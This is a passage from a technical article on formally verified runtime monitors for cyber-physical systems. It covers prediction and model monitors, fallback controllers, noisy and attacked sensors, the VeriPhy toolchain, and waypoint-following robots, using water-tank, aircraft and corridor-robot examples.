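x + (f⁺ + δ)·ε ≤ m,     that is,     f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ
```

If f⁺ + δ is zero or negative, the level cannot rise, and the inequality holds for any level up to m. With δ = 0.05 the limit becomes f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − 0.05. At a level of 9 the controller may now request at most 0.45, and with that request the worst disturbance brings the level to exactly 10.

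The stricter limit matters only near the edge. At a level of 5, the limit falls from 2.5 to 2.45, so a controller that commands an inflow of 1 is unaffected. At a level of 10, the limit is −0.05, so the controller has to drain a little. A net flow of zero is no longer acceptable because a small leak would cause an overflow.

The theorem for this monitor shows that if J holds in the measured state and the monitor accepts the command, then J holds throughout the next cycle for every disturbance within δ. This includes the moments between measurements, which the model monitor's theorem does not cover.

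The monitor predicts J and not just the safety condition, because the next cycle has to start from a state in which safe control is still possible.

The prediction monitor's formula includes the controller monitor's, so any command that passes the prediction monitor also passes the controller monitor. Running both still helps find the cause of a problem. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the controller has deviated from the proved model. If only the prediction monitor rejects it, the command would be safe in the model but leaves too little margin for disturbance.

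### Keeping the disturbance out of the safety proof

Mitsch and Platzer prove safety for the ideal motion and use the disturbed motion only for the monitor. This saves work because the prediction covers a single cycle, while a safety proof for the disturbed tank would need an invariant that holds over any number of disturbed cycles.

The prediction monitor also doesn't need an exact solution of the differential equation. Like a safety claim, its condition covers all motions, so differential invariants are enough. For the tank, one such invariant is x ≤ x₀ + (f + δ)·t, where x₀ is the level at the start of the cycle. It holds because x never grows faster than f + δ, the rate at which the right side grows. The method can therefore provide prediction monitors for some equations that were too difficult for model monitors in 2016.

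The 2016 evaluation produced only one prediction monitor, for the tank. Its formula had 43 operators, and deriving it in KeYmaera 3 took 135 proof steps, 31 of them manual. KeYmaera X could not yet handle the inequalities in the disturbed motion.

A drawback of keeping the two motions apart is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that an acceptable command exists. It covers only what follows when the monitor accepts one. Suppose δ is 1.5 and the tank level is 10. An acceptable flow would have to be −1.5 or lower, but the drain carries at most 1, so the monitor rejects every possible command, including the fallback. The check in the previous cycle would not have prevented this, because a level of 10 satisfies J.

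A designer therefore has to show separately that the fallback passes the prediction monitor in every state that satisfies J. For the tank, with full draining as the fallback, this is true exactly when δ is at most 1.

### What a fallback can repair

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) write in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that once a physical machine has acted, "there is no way of reverting time". They define a fallback as any program whose outputs all pass the controller monitor, and prove two theorems about what it achieves after an alarm.

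The first theorem covers bad commands. Suppose J holds in the measured state and the controller monitor rejects the controller's command. The fallback starts again from the measured state and issues a different command, which by definition the proved controller could have issued. The fallback followed by the modeled motion is therefore an ordinary cycle of the model, so the safety proof guarantees that J holds at the end. The rejected command does no harm because it existed only in the computer's memory.

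The second theorem covers physical deviations. If one cycle passes the model monitor and the next fails, J holds at the state between them (the turning point), because everything up to then fitted the model. If the fallback acts at the turning point and the motion then follows the model, J also holds afterwards.

The proof is nearly the same as for the first theorem, but the result is much less useful during operation. The alarm comes at the end of the deviating cycle, but the fallback would have had to act at its beginning. In the example with the level at 9, the theorem shows that draining the tank at second 0 would have prevented the overflow if the water had then moved as modeled. At second 2, when the alarm sounds, the level is already 10.1. The 2018 paper describes its theorems as establishing "the effectiveness of fallback control" after an alarm. They do this for bad commands, but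 for physical deviations they show only that an earlier fallback would have worked in the model.

A fallback can achieve more or less after the alarm depending on whether J still holds. If it does, the argument of the first theorem applies from the new state onwards. J still held in the simulated tank at second 14, with the level below the maximum. A prediction monitor can guarantee in advance that J will hold when the alarm sounds, provided the monitor accepted the previous command and the disturbance stays within δ.

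The motion must also follow the model again once the fallback takes over. The disturbance that caused an alarm may well continue. If it stays within δ and the fallback command also passes the prediction monitor, the tank remains safe. But a fallback usually acts through the same valves as the normal controller. Suppose the level is 9.5 and the valves are stuck at a net inflow of 0.5. A command to drain at full rate has no effect, and the tank overflows after one second. The real flow differs from the commanded flow by 1.5, far more than the assumed 0.05, so none of these theorems applies.

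### Finding a fallback and planning for a late alarm

Both theorems assume that the fallback has a command that passes the controller monitor. For the tank, a flow of zero passes at every level from 0 to m. The assumption is harder to establish in the 2018 paper's own example, where one aircraft must avoid another and its pilot can either fly straight or enter a circle. The model attaches a separate condition to each option. If neither condition holds, the model has no further runs from that state, so a proof that all runs are safe does not by itself rule out such a state. Ruling it out requires proving a ⟨ctrl⟩ statement, which says that the controller has at least one run from every state satisfying J.

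Engineers usually write a fallback by hand for each system. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes how to generate one automatically. The method replaces each free choice in the controller model with a variable and passes the resulting formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. In the paper's example, the solver returns 0 for one variable and 4 for another, which means "take the left branch and choose x := 4". If no values satisfy the formula, the controller has no permitted command in that state. The search must run while the machine operates, and it takes more computation than evaluating a fixed formula.

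Another approach is to plan for an alarm that may come one step late. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) applies this idea to model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a sequence of inputs, carries out the first and then plans again. At every step, the method computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that leads to a safe recovery region, and requires both to start with the same input. If the monitor detects a fault one step later, the machine has already carried out the first input of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest.

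That paper deals with faults in perception, where the estimated state differs from the true state by more than an assumed bound. Its guarantee holds only if the monitor never misses such a fault. Like the prediction monitor, the method checks before each action that a fallback will still be available one step later, and relies on a bound on what can go wrong during that step.

### Why there is no guarantee without a bound

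Two readings that fit the model do not rule out an overflow between them, but a limit on the rate of change can do so. If the level changes by at most L per second, and two readings a and b are ε seconds apart, the level between them can never exceed

```
(a + b + L·ε) / 2
```

because it has to climb from a and return to b in the available time. For two readings of 6, two seconds apart, the highest possible level is 7 if L is 1, and 11 if L is 5. Measuring more often lowers this figure for a known L. If L is unknown, no measuring rate gives any limit at all.

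Mitsch and Platzer cite a general result of this kind that Platzer and Edmund Clarke published in 2007. Evaluating a continuous system at individual points cannot determine which states it can reach, even approximately, without a known bound on its rates of change. Predictions likewise need a bound on the deviation from the model. Without one, for any command and any amount of free room in the tank, some disturbance is strong enough to cause an overflow before the next measurement.

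Without a bound, the monitors still give correct results about the measured states, and an alarm still leads to a fallback. Mitsch and Platzer call this "best-effort mitigation" and distinguish it from guaranteed safety. The fallback starts as soon as a measurement reveals the deviation, but that may be too late.

Suppose a tank with m = 10 is at level 5, the commanded flow is zero and the control cycle lasts two seconds. A disturbance of 1 per second raises the level to 7 before the alarm. Full draining then cancels the disturbance, and the level stays at 7. A disturbance of 3 per second raises the level to 11, which is above m, so the fallback comes too late. With the same monitors and fallback, the outcome here depends only on the size of the disturbance.

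The bound δ is an assumption that engineers have to estimate from knowledge of the machine, because the safety proof cannot supply it. A long record of small disturbances doesn't prove that a larger one is impossible. Similarly, an opponent that has always moved slowly may be able to move faster.

Measurements can show that δ was too small only after the disturbance has exceeded it. With a level of 9, a flow of 0.45 and δ = 0.05, the level after two seconds should lie between 9.8 and 10. If the sensors and the clock are accurate, a reading of 10.3 would show that the disturbance exceeded its bound, but the tank would already have overflowed.

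## Monitoring with noisy sensors and hidden quantities

The monitors described so far treat each reading as the exact value, so ordinary sensor errors would trigger them in nearly every cycle. Some quantities, such as the actual flow through a worn valve, have no sensor at all. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore change the monitor to accept two successive readings if some possible true values close enough to those readings would fit the model.

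### A valve that does not deliver the commanded flow

Suppose first that the sensors are exact but the valve is not. The controller commands a flow f, and the real flow r differs from f by at most δ and stays constant during the cycle. No sensor measures r, so the monitor cannot compare it with anything. Mitsch and Platzer put a quantifier in front of its final value:

```
⟨α⟩ ∃r⁺ ( x = x⁺  ∧  f = f⁺  ∧  t = t⁺  ∧  r = r⁺ )
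```

This is true if the model has a run that ends with the measured level, command and time, and with any real flow at all. For the tank, the equation for the level turns into an inequality:

```
|x⁺ − x − f⁺·t⁺| ≤ δ·t⁺
```

In the earlier example, the level was 6, the flow 0.5 and the cycle two seconds, so the model predicted 7, and a reading of 7.1 raised the alarm. With δ = 0.05, the monitor accepts every level from 6.9 to 7.1.

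The disturbance here is part of the model α, unlike in the prediction monitor, so the safety proof must cover it and the tank's controller must obey the prediction monitor's stricter flow limit from the start. If the loop invariant J holds at the beginning of a cycle and the monitor accepts the cycle, J also holds at the end. This is true even if the accepted run has a different r from the real one, as long as J does not mention r.

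### Readings in place of true values

With a noisy sensor, the hidden quantity is the level itself. Let x be the true level, x̂ the reading, and Δ the measurement error bound, the largest assumed difference between the two. In the model, the controller now chooses a flow from x̂, the water moves for one cycle, and the sensor returns an arbitrary value within Δ of the new true level. The monitor condition has two quantifiers, one for the true level before the cycle and one for the true level after it:

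```
∃x within Δ of x̂ :  ⟨α⟩ ∃x⁺ ( x = x⁺  ∧  x̂ = x̂⁺  ∧  f = f⁺  ∧  t = t⁺ )
```

Quantifier elimination removes both before the machine runs. For the tank, leaving aside the limits that matter only when it is nearly empty, the result is

```
|x̂⁺ − x̂ − f⁺·t⁺| ≤ 2Δ
```

with one Δ for the error of each reading. If Δ is 0.1 and the first reading is 6, the monitor accepts a second reading between 6.8 and 7.2.

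Safety proofs usually place the measurement at the start of the cycle, but this condition requires both readings within one cycle, so the measurement goes at the end. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the same invariant works for both orders, so the engineer doesn't need a second safety proof.

### Every value for the controller, one value for the monitor

The level that satisfies the monitor's condition need not be the actual level. For example, let m = 10, ε = 2 and Δ = 0.1, with a reading of 9. The level is then at most 9.1, so limiting the flow to (10 − 9.1)/2 = 0.45 prevents an overflow if the water follows the model. Suppose, however, that the level is 9.1 and a leak into the tank adds 0.1 per second. After two seconds the level is 9.1 + 0.55 · 2 = 10.2, and the sensor may report 10.1. The model predicts a reading of 9 + 0.45 · 2 = 9.9, and the monitor allows a difference of 0.2, so it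 raises no alarm even though the tank has overflowed.

The controller therefore needs a larger margin. Mitsch and Platzer require J to hold for every value within Δ of the reading, and they call a model contraction-safe if each control cycle preserves this stronger condition:

```
( ∀x within Δ of x̂ : J )  →  [α] ( ∀x within Δ of x̂ : J )
```

To rule out an overflow, the reading must never exceed m − Δ, which is 9.9 here. In one cycle the reading can rise by f·ε plus 2Δ of noise, so the limit on the flow becomes

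```
f ≤ (m − x̂ − 3Δ)/ε
```

At a reading of 9 this allows 0.35. The monitor then accepts a second reading of at most 9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 9.9, so the true level is at most 10. One Δ of the margin covers the error in the first reading. The other two cover deviations that the monitor cannot distinguish from noise.

The general theorem follows by the same reasoning. Suppose J holds for every value near the first reading and the monitor accepts the second. Then the model has at least one run, from some possible true value, that ends with the second reading. Contraction safety applies to every run, including this one, so J holds for every value within Δ of the second reading. If the sensor is as accurate as assumed, the actual value is one of these. The monitor needs only one fitting run because the proof uses only that run's final reading, which was measured.

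Mitsch and Platzer do not explain how to design a contraction-safe controller, which they regard as a research field of its own.

### An intruder whose speed drifts

In Mitsch and Platzer's collision avoidance example, the intruder aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The conditions on the pilot's two options depend on the intruder's position, heading and speed. When the speed comes from a sensor with an error of at most Δ, the conditions must hold for every speed within Δ of the reading.

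Since the model treats the intruder's speed as constant, two successive readings can differ by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the maximum sensor error. Mitsch and Platzer plot an example with a true speed of 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. The first few readings vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and the monitor correctly accepts even a jump from one end of this range to the other. When the true speed begins to drift, the monitor accepts two more readings and raises the alarm at the third, which differs from the previous reading by more than 0.2.

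A monitor that compares only successive readings can accept a slow drift indefinitely. Over n steps the readings can move by up to 2Δn, and the first and last readings can each be off by up to Δ, so the true speed can change by up to 2Δ(n+1). With Δ = 0.1, an intruder's speed could rise from 0.5 to 2.7 in ten steps without an alarm.

The paper states a bound of 2Δ for a single step, which is too small. If Δ is 0.1, the true speed can rise from 0.4 to 0.8, a change of 4Δ, while the sensor reads 0.5 and then 0.7. The monitor accepts these readings because a constant speed of 0.6 fits both. A patent on the method, *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), gives the correct bound of 4Δ.

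The drift is consistent with the safety theorem, because contraction safety has to hold for every sequence of readings that the monitor would accept. But it makes contraction safety much harder to achieve. A tank controller can respond to a slowly rising level by draining the tank. A pilot cannot slow the intruder down, so the pilot would have to keep enough distance for any speed the readings might drift to, which in practice leaves little room to fly.

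### Keeping the history in two numbers

The readings as a whole reveal the drift much earlier than any pair of them. If the speed is constant, it must lie within Δ of every reading so far. The monitor does not have to store the readings to check this. It stores two numbers, l and u, such that the speeds still possible run from v̂ + l to v̂ + u, where v̂ is the latest reading. At the start l = −Δ and u = Δ. With v̂₀, l₀ and u₀ for the previous values, each new reading changes them to

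```
l = max( −Δ,  v̂₀ − v̂ + l₀ )
u = min(  Δ,  v̂₀ − v̂ + u₀ )
```

The second term in each line is the old limit, measured from the new reading. If l exceeds u, no constant speed fits all the readings, and the monitor raises an alarm. For a quantity that changes in the model, such as the tank level, the rule first shifts the old limits by the modeled change.

In the following made-up run, Δ is 0.1 and the intruder starts to accelerate at step 4:

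| Step | True speed | Reading | Change | Speeds that fit every reading | Check of successive readings | Check of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | | 0.35 to 0.55 | | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.11 | 0.46 to 0.55 | accepts | accepts |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.46 to 0.55 | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.10 | 0.48 to 0.55 | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.06 | 0.54 to 0.55 | accepts | accepts |
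| 5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.08 | none | accepts | alarm |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.16 | | accepts | |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.09 | +0.21 | | alarm | |

At step 1, for example, v̂₀ − v̂ is −0.11. This gives l = max(−0.1, −0.21) = −0.1 and u = min(0.1, −0.01) = −0.01, so the possible speeds run from 0.46 to 0.55. The check that uses the history raises an alarm at step 5, but the check of successive readings doesn't raise one until step 7, when the speed has doubled.

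All accepted readings lie within Δ of one common speed, and each true speed lies within Δ of its reading, so the true speed can still change by up to 4Δ without an alarm. Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not grow with the number of steps.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove a safety theorem for the history-based monitor. It requires the controller to be safe only for values in the narrowed interval, so the controller can act less cautiously as readings accumulate. But the proof assumes that the true value lies in that interval, and accurate sensors guarantee this only while the true value follows the model. At step 4 the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.55, yet the monitor accepts although the true speed is 0.6. A controller that relied on this interval would not account for the intruder's true speed.

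A designer can avoid this gap by keeping the full margin Δ in the controller and using the history only to detect deviations. Every step that passes the history check also passes the check of successive readings, so the first theorem still applies.

### Formula sizes and accuracy in simulation

Hidden values make monitors harder to derive because the quantifiers over them remain after the usual proof steps. Controllers refer only to sensor readings, so a hidden value occurs in few parts of the formula. Mitsch and Platzer use this by splitting the formula into its alternatives and moving everything that does not contain the hidden value out of the quantifier. This leaves several small quantifier elimination problems instead of one large one.

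They derived monitors for five models, each in its original form, with disturbed actuators and with noisy sensors. For the aircraft, whose equations have no polynomial solution, they first replaced the motion with its differential invariants, as in the example of the circling point. These are the results for noisy sensors:

| Model | Operators with quantifiers | Operators in final monitor | Precision | Recall |
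|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Aircraft | 102 | 169 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Road traffic | 208 | 877 | not simulated | not simulated |
| Ground robot | 513 | 10,980 | not simulated | not simulated |

The robot was by far the hardest case. Quantifier elimination alone took 19 minutes, and the formula is large because the simplification step reached its two-minute limit.

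In their simulations, Mitsch and Platzer injected random disturbances into the actuators and recorded them so they could tell whether an alarm was justified at each step. Most figures are averages over 100 runs of 50 cycles, but those for the aircraft come from only five runs of 15 cycles. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly, whether or not the model included actuator disturbance.

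Precision and recall here treat an accepted step as the positive result, rather than an alarm as is usual. Precision is the share of accepted steps that fitted the model, so a value below 1 means the monitor accepted some steps it should have rejected (misses). Recall is the share of fitting steps that the monitor accepted, so a value below 1 means false alarms. For the tank, 6% of the accepted steps were misses, and 7% of the fitting steps raised a false alarm. The aircraft monitor had no misses but rejected 19% of the fitting steps.

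These numbers don't show what share of disturbances the monitors caught, which also depends on how many they rejected. Misses are expected, because a small disturbance can look like noise, but the false alarms are more surprising. If a step fits the model and the sensor readings stay within Δ of the actual values, those values satisfy the monitor's condition. The condition alone therefore can't cause a false alarm, though a derived formula that is stricter than the condition could.

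### Sets and probabilities in newer monitors

Two numbers can summarize the history of one speed exactly, but several related quantities need a more complicated shape. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn et al., 2026) uses zonotopes to track the possible positions of a robot arm. A zonotope is a symmetric shape defined by a centre and a list of vectors. It contains every point that can be reached from the centre by adding all the vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. New measurements lengthen the list, so the monitor regularly has to replace the shape with a simpler one that encloses it. The paper proposes choosing among the existing methods for this by predicting how each would affect the shape a few steps later.

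Their monitor raises the alarm if any possible position of the arm is inside a forbidden region. It therefore never misses a violation as long as the errors stay within their bounds, but every enlargement of the shape can add false alarms. ModelPlex's condition instead accepts a step if any possible value fits, and relies on the safety proof to cover all the other values. On a simulated arm with five joints, choosing the method at each step reduced false alarms compared with always using the same one. The zonotopes also show that the two-number history is a special case, because with many linked quantities, a monitor on a small computer has to give up some precision to keep the history at all.

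A fixed bound Δ treats all errors within it alike, however unlikely they are. A monitor can instead estimate probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between hidden states with certain probabilities and each state produces observations. They learn a range for each probability from simulated runs. The monitor then computes the highest possible risk of a violation in the next few steps, given these ranges and the observations so far. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, this estimate is never lower than that of a monitor that uses the true probabilities.

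*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) presents the first method for constructing such monitors, as finite automata, with a guarantee of correctness. It also proves that checking a candidate automaton is coNP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist.

Using probabilities can make a monitor less needlessly cautious about random noise and ordinary traffic, but they are less reliable against an adversary, who can choose an action because it was rare in the training runs.

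### Manipulated sensors

The theorems for noisy sensors assume that no reading is wrong by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors and corrects outliers, to keep errors within this bound. A contraction-safe controller is safe for every value within Δ of the reading, so the theorems hold whether the error is random or chosen by an attacker. They do not cover an attacker who can shift readings by more than Δ, and who may be able to choose false readings that fit the model.

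Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, study such an attacker in dL. They prove properties of the design rather than build a runtime monitor. Their models have separate variables for a physical value and its reading, for example v_p and v_s for a car's speed. The assignment `v_s := v_p` models an intact sensor. An attack replaces it with `v_s := *`, which lets the attacker choose any reading. A system is robustly safe if the attacked version is safe whenever the original is.

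To prove this, Xiang and colleagues compare the system's runs with and without the attack. Suppose every run under attack has a matching run without it, in which certain variables have the same values at the start and end of each control cycle. If these variables include all those in the starting condition and the safety condition, the system is robustly safe, because any unsafe run under attack would match an unsafe run without it. This comparison can succeed even for a system whose safety nobody can yet prove.

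A car that brakes for an obstacle is not robustly safe if it relies on a single speed sensor, but it is if it uses a majority vote of three sensors and the attacker controls at most one. This result assumes that the two intact sensors agree exactly. Real sensors would not, but taking the middle of the three readings would still provide the error bound that ModelPlex requires. If at least two readings are within Δ of the true speed, the middle one is too, whatever the third reading is.

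The second proof technique puts both versions into one program and runs them side by side with the same driver decisions and cycle lengths. KeYmaera X can then prove that chosen variables stay equal. Xiang and colleagues used it to show that false readings from a car's cabin thermometer cannot affect its position or speed. They also modeled an anti-lock brake, because earlier research had shown that an electromagnetic device near the wheel can replace the speed signal. The brake is not robustly safe with one sensor per wheel, and they again examine a vote among three sensors as the countermeasure.

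Assuming that an attacker can change sensor readings arbitrarily is often too pessimistic, because large jumps would trigger an alarm. In *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024) therefore limit the false reading to a fixed distance from the true value. This bound has the same mathematical form as Δ. They measure how much safety margin such an attack removes.

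One example is a cooling system that must keep the temperature at or below 105 degrees. It starts at 100, warms by one degree per minute, and cools by half a degree per minute when a reading is above 100. With an intact sensor, the temperature never exceeds 101, which leaves a margin of 4 degrees. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.3 degrees can delay the cooling until the temperature reaches 101.3, which reduces the margin to 3.7 degrees, or 92.5% of the original. The same attack does not reduce the range of safe starting temperatures, because from 100.3 to 105 degrees even the falsified reading is high enough to keep the cooling on.

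## From monitor formula to running code, and tests on vehicles

Every monitor described so far is a formula over the real numbers, but a processor stores only finitely many digits of a number. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, notes that such formulas are "not obviously executable" for this reason. Someone has to translate the formula into a program, and a mistake in the translation can leave the program without the safety guarantee that was proved.

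A number can be too large for its data type, as well as too precise. Suppose a program stores speeds in millimetres per second as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and tests whether a vehicle can still stop by checking that v² is at most 2b times the remaining distance. At 50 metres per second, v² is 2.5 billion. On most processors the result wraps around to about −1.8 billion, so the vehicle passes the check at any distance.

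Errors can also come from outside the arithmetic. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into incorrect machine code. A program can pause to free unused memory and finish its check after the control cycle has ended. The code that fetches the sensor readings can deliver them in the wrong unit or order, so that the monitor applies a correct formula to bad data.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of tools that turns a model already proved safe into machine code and proves at each stage that the safety result carries over.

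### Interval arithmetic with a third answer

ModelPlex already evaluated its monitors with intervals of floating-point numbers. VeriPhy uses intervals of 32-bit integers, which almost all hardware supports and which keep the correctness proof simple. The program computes in 64 bits, where operations on 32-bit numbers can't overflow, and replaces any result outside the 32-bit range with a special value for infinity. In the stopping example, v² becomes infinity instead of a negative number, and the vehicle fails the check.

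A comparison of two intervals has three possible results. The statement a < b is true if the upper bound of a is below the lower bound of b, and false if the lower bound of a is at or above the upper bound of b. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". Bohrer and colleagues prove that if every interval contains the real value, the results "true" and "false" are correct. The program treats "unknown" like "false", so it can't miss a violation because of an imprecise calculation.

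This makes the check stricter than the original formula. If a robot may drive only when the obstacle is at least 5.5 cm away, and the interval for the distance runs from 5.4 to 5.6 cm, the robot has to stop even if the true distance is 5.6 cm. Intervals also lose track of how quantities are connected. Let x lie between 1 and 2, and y between 0 and 1. Then x ≤ x + y is certainly true. But the left side has the interval from 1 to 2 and the right side the interval from 1 to 3, so the comparison gives "unknown". (The article lists this example as true, which doesn't follow from its own rules.)

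### VeriPhy, from proved model to machine code

The running example is a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. It can set its speed v instantly to any value up to a maximum V:

```
( ( ?d ≥ ε·V;  v := *;  ?0 ≤ v ≤ V   ∪   v := 0 );   // drive or stop
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε } )*                  // move, then repeat
```

The robot may drive only if it could travel at full speed for a whole control cycle without reaching the obstacle. The safety claim is that d, the distance to the obstacle, never falls below zero. VeriPhy first has KeYmaera X check a proof of this claim.

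ModelPlex then derives a controller monitor and a model monitor. The controller monitor accepts a speed v⁺ if it is zero, or if d ≥ ε·V and v⁺ lies between 0 and V. An exact model monitor would require d⁺ = d − v·t⁺, which ordinary sensor error would violate all the time. VeriPhy uses an invariant from the safety proof instead:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε   ∧   d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)
```

This means that the remaining distance is enough to continue at speed v for the rest of the cycle. VeriPhy puts both monitors into a new hybrid program, the sandbox, which repeats these steps:

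```
get a command from the untrusted controller
if the controller monitor is not definitely true, use the fallback command
send the command to the motors
read the sensors
if the model monitor is not definitely true, report a violation and leave the loop
```

KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox is safe whatever the untrusted controller does. The proof treats the next sensor reading as an arbitrary value that has passed the model monitor, so it covers the moments of measurement but not the time between them.

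KeYmaera X has no theory of machine integers or compilers, so the remaining stages use two general-purpose theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. Bohrer and colleagues first make KeYmaera X export its proofs, then write a proof checker and verify it in Isabelle/HOL. The proofs for their sandboxes run to about 200,000 steps. Checking them inside Isabelle/HOL would take days, so they compile the checker into a standalone program, which checks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. They also prove the interval arithmetic correct in Isabelle/HOL.

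The next stage writes the sandbox as a program in the programming language CakeML. A proof in HOL4 shows that this program does only what the sandbox allows. The program frees unused memory once per cycle, which makes its running time predictable, and if a cycle still takes longer than ε, the model monitor reports it. The CakeML compiler then produces code for ARM or x64 processors, and the compiler's correctness theorem covers this step.

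Together, the stages guarantee that the robot is in a safe state if the sensor readings were correct and the machine code ran until someone stopped it, with no violation reported and without running out of memory. If the machine code reports a violation, it hands control to unverified code written by the user.

### What the chain takes on trust

Some of the remaining assumptions concern software. Bohrer and colleagues assume that the cores of the two general-purpose provers, about 12,000 lines together, are sound. They translated definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 by hand. They also trust the program that reads the exported proofs and the solver for real arithmetic, and they assume that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory.

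The larger assumption is about the connection to the outside world. The CakeML program calls six external functions, for example to read the sensors or drive the motors, and an engineer supplies the code behind them. For the robot, the sensor function consists of two lines of C, one that reads the distance and one that reads the time. The proof assumes that both readings are correct.

Suppose the distance sensor freezes at 75 cm. The reading satisfies both monitors in every cycle, so the robot drives into the wall without an alarm. At 25 cm per second, the exact equation predicts 70 cm after a cycle of 0.2 seconds, but the sensor still reports 75 cm. Even with a measurement error bound of 3 cm, the history check from the previous chapter would find the contradiction in the second cycle. VeriPhy's model monitor can't detect the freeze because its formula doesn't contain the previous distance.

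An approaching obstacle exposes the same weakness. If the robot drives at 25 cm per second towards an obstacle that approaches at 50 cm per second, the distance between them shrinks by 15 cm every 0.2 seconds, from 40 cm to 25 to 10. All of these readings pass, because the model monitor requires only half a centimetre at the end of such a cycle, and 10 cm is still enough for the controller monitor. The robot and the obstacle collide before the next reading. The model assumes that the obstacle stands still. Checking the exact equation would have revealed the error after one cycle, when the reading was 25 cm instead of the predicted 35.

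### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy for the corridor robot, a train controller and a model of accelerated motion. They ran the corridor robot's program on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive Raspberry Pi robot, with a laser distance sensor that is off by up to 3 cm and detects about 94% of obstacles. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly to read the sensor. The program stored distances in micrometres as 32-bit numbers, and the largest distance, 75 cm, needs only 20 bits.

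In the hardware tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it. One controller kept a constant speed and stopped the robot in time, close to the obstacle. A deliberately faulty controller suddenly commanded full speed near the obstacle. The controller monitor rejected this command, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. These distances fit the model, in which the robot may no longer drive once it is less than ε·V, or 5.5 cm, from the obstacle. When the experimenters moved the obstacle towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

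The simulated tests added sensor disturbances and a malicious obstacle. The monitor raised no alarm for small disturbances but reported violations for large ones and for the malicious obstacle. The article's text says the fallback kept these runs safe, but the caption of its plot describes them as collisions caused by the environment. The robot's only fallback is to stop, which doesn't prevent an obstacle from driving into it.

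### Following waypoints

A car has to steer and can't set its speed instantly, so *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) models a vehicle that follows waypoints. Each waypoint is a position on a planned path with a permitted range of speeds. The planner is responsible for choosing waypoints that avoid collisions.

The model describes everything from the vehicle's point of view. The vehicle is always at the origin, and (x, y) is the position of the next waypoint, with x pointing forward and y to the left. The controller chooses an acceleration a and a curvature k, which is zero for a straight path:

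```
{ x′ = v·(k·y − 1),   y′ = −v·k·x,   v′ = a,   t′ = 1   &   t ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0 }
```

The waypoint approaches the vehicle at speed v on a straight path, and also moves sideways on a curve. Describing the motion this way avoids sines and cosines, which the prover's arithmetic can't handle.

No real vehicle follows an arc exactly, so the model includes a position tolerance, here called p. The waypoint has to stay within a band around the arc:

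```
|k|·p ≤ 1   ∧   |k·(x² + y² − p²)/2 − y| < p
```

For a straight path the second condition reduces to |y| < p. Another condition concerns speed. The vehicle may exceed the waypoint's upper speed limit h for a while if it has enough room to slow down. With braking power B, the condition on a straight path is

```
v·ε + a·ε²/2 + ((v + a·ε)² − h²)/(2B) + p  ≤  x
```

The first two terms are the distance covered in the next control cycle, and the third is the distance needed to brake to h afterwards. For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, with a limit of 8, B = 1.5, a cycle of 0.03 seconds and a tolerance of 0.2 metres. To hold its speed for one more cycle, the vehicle must be at least 0.3 + 12 + 0.2 = 12.5 metres from the waypoint.

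Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the vehicle is within p of the waypoint, its speed is in the permitted range. A parked vehicle satisfies this trivially, so they also proved a liveness property. From any state the vehicle can reach while moving forward with the waypoint still ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings it to the waypoint at a permitted speed. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and the liveness proof 589.

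Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy to produce a monitor from this model and tested it, with a tolerance of one metre, in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than the model. No run violated the safety condition. The controller monitor failed at most 4.7% of the time, but the model monitor failed far more often. On a rectangular track it failed 8% of the time with the gentlest automatic controller and 41% with a human driver. On a track with tight turns, the figures were 4% and 21%. On a track with wide, fast curves, it failed 66% of the time with all three of the better automatic controllers. They conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, but this isn't true of the fast track.

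Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the controller monitor from this model in a racing simulator. Disturbances made it hard for the car to satisfy the monitor constantly, and a cautious fallback that slows the car would disrupt driving even after small violations. They therefore added a check that computes every position the car could reach in the near future. If none is off the track or inside an obstacle, the normal controller keeps control despite the violation. Otherwise, a fallback steers the car towards a stored state that passed both checks.

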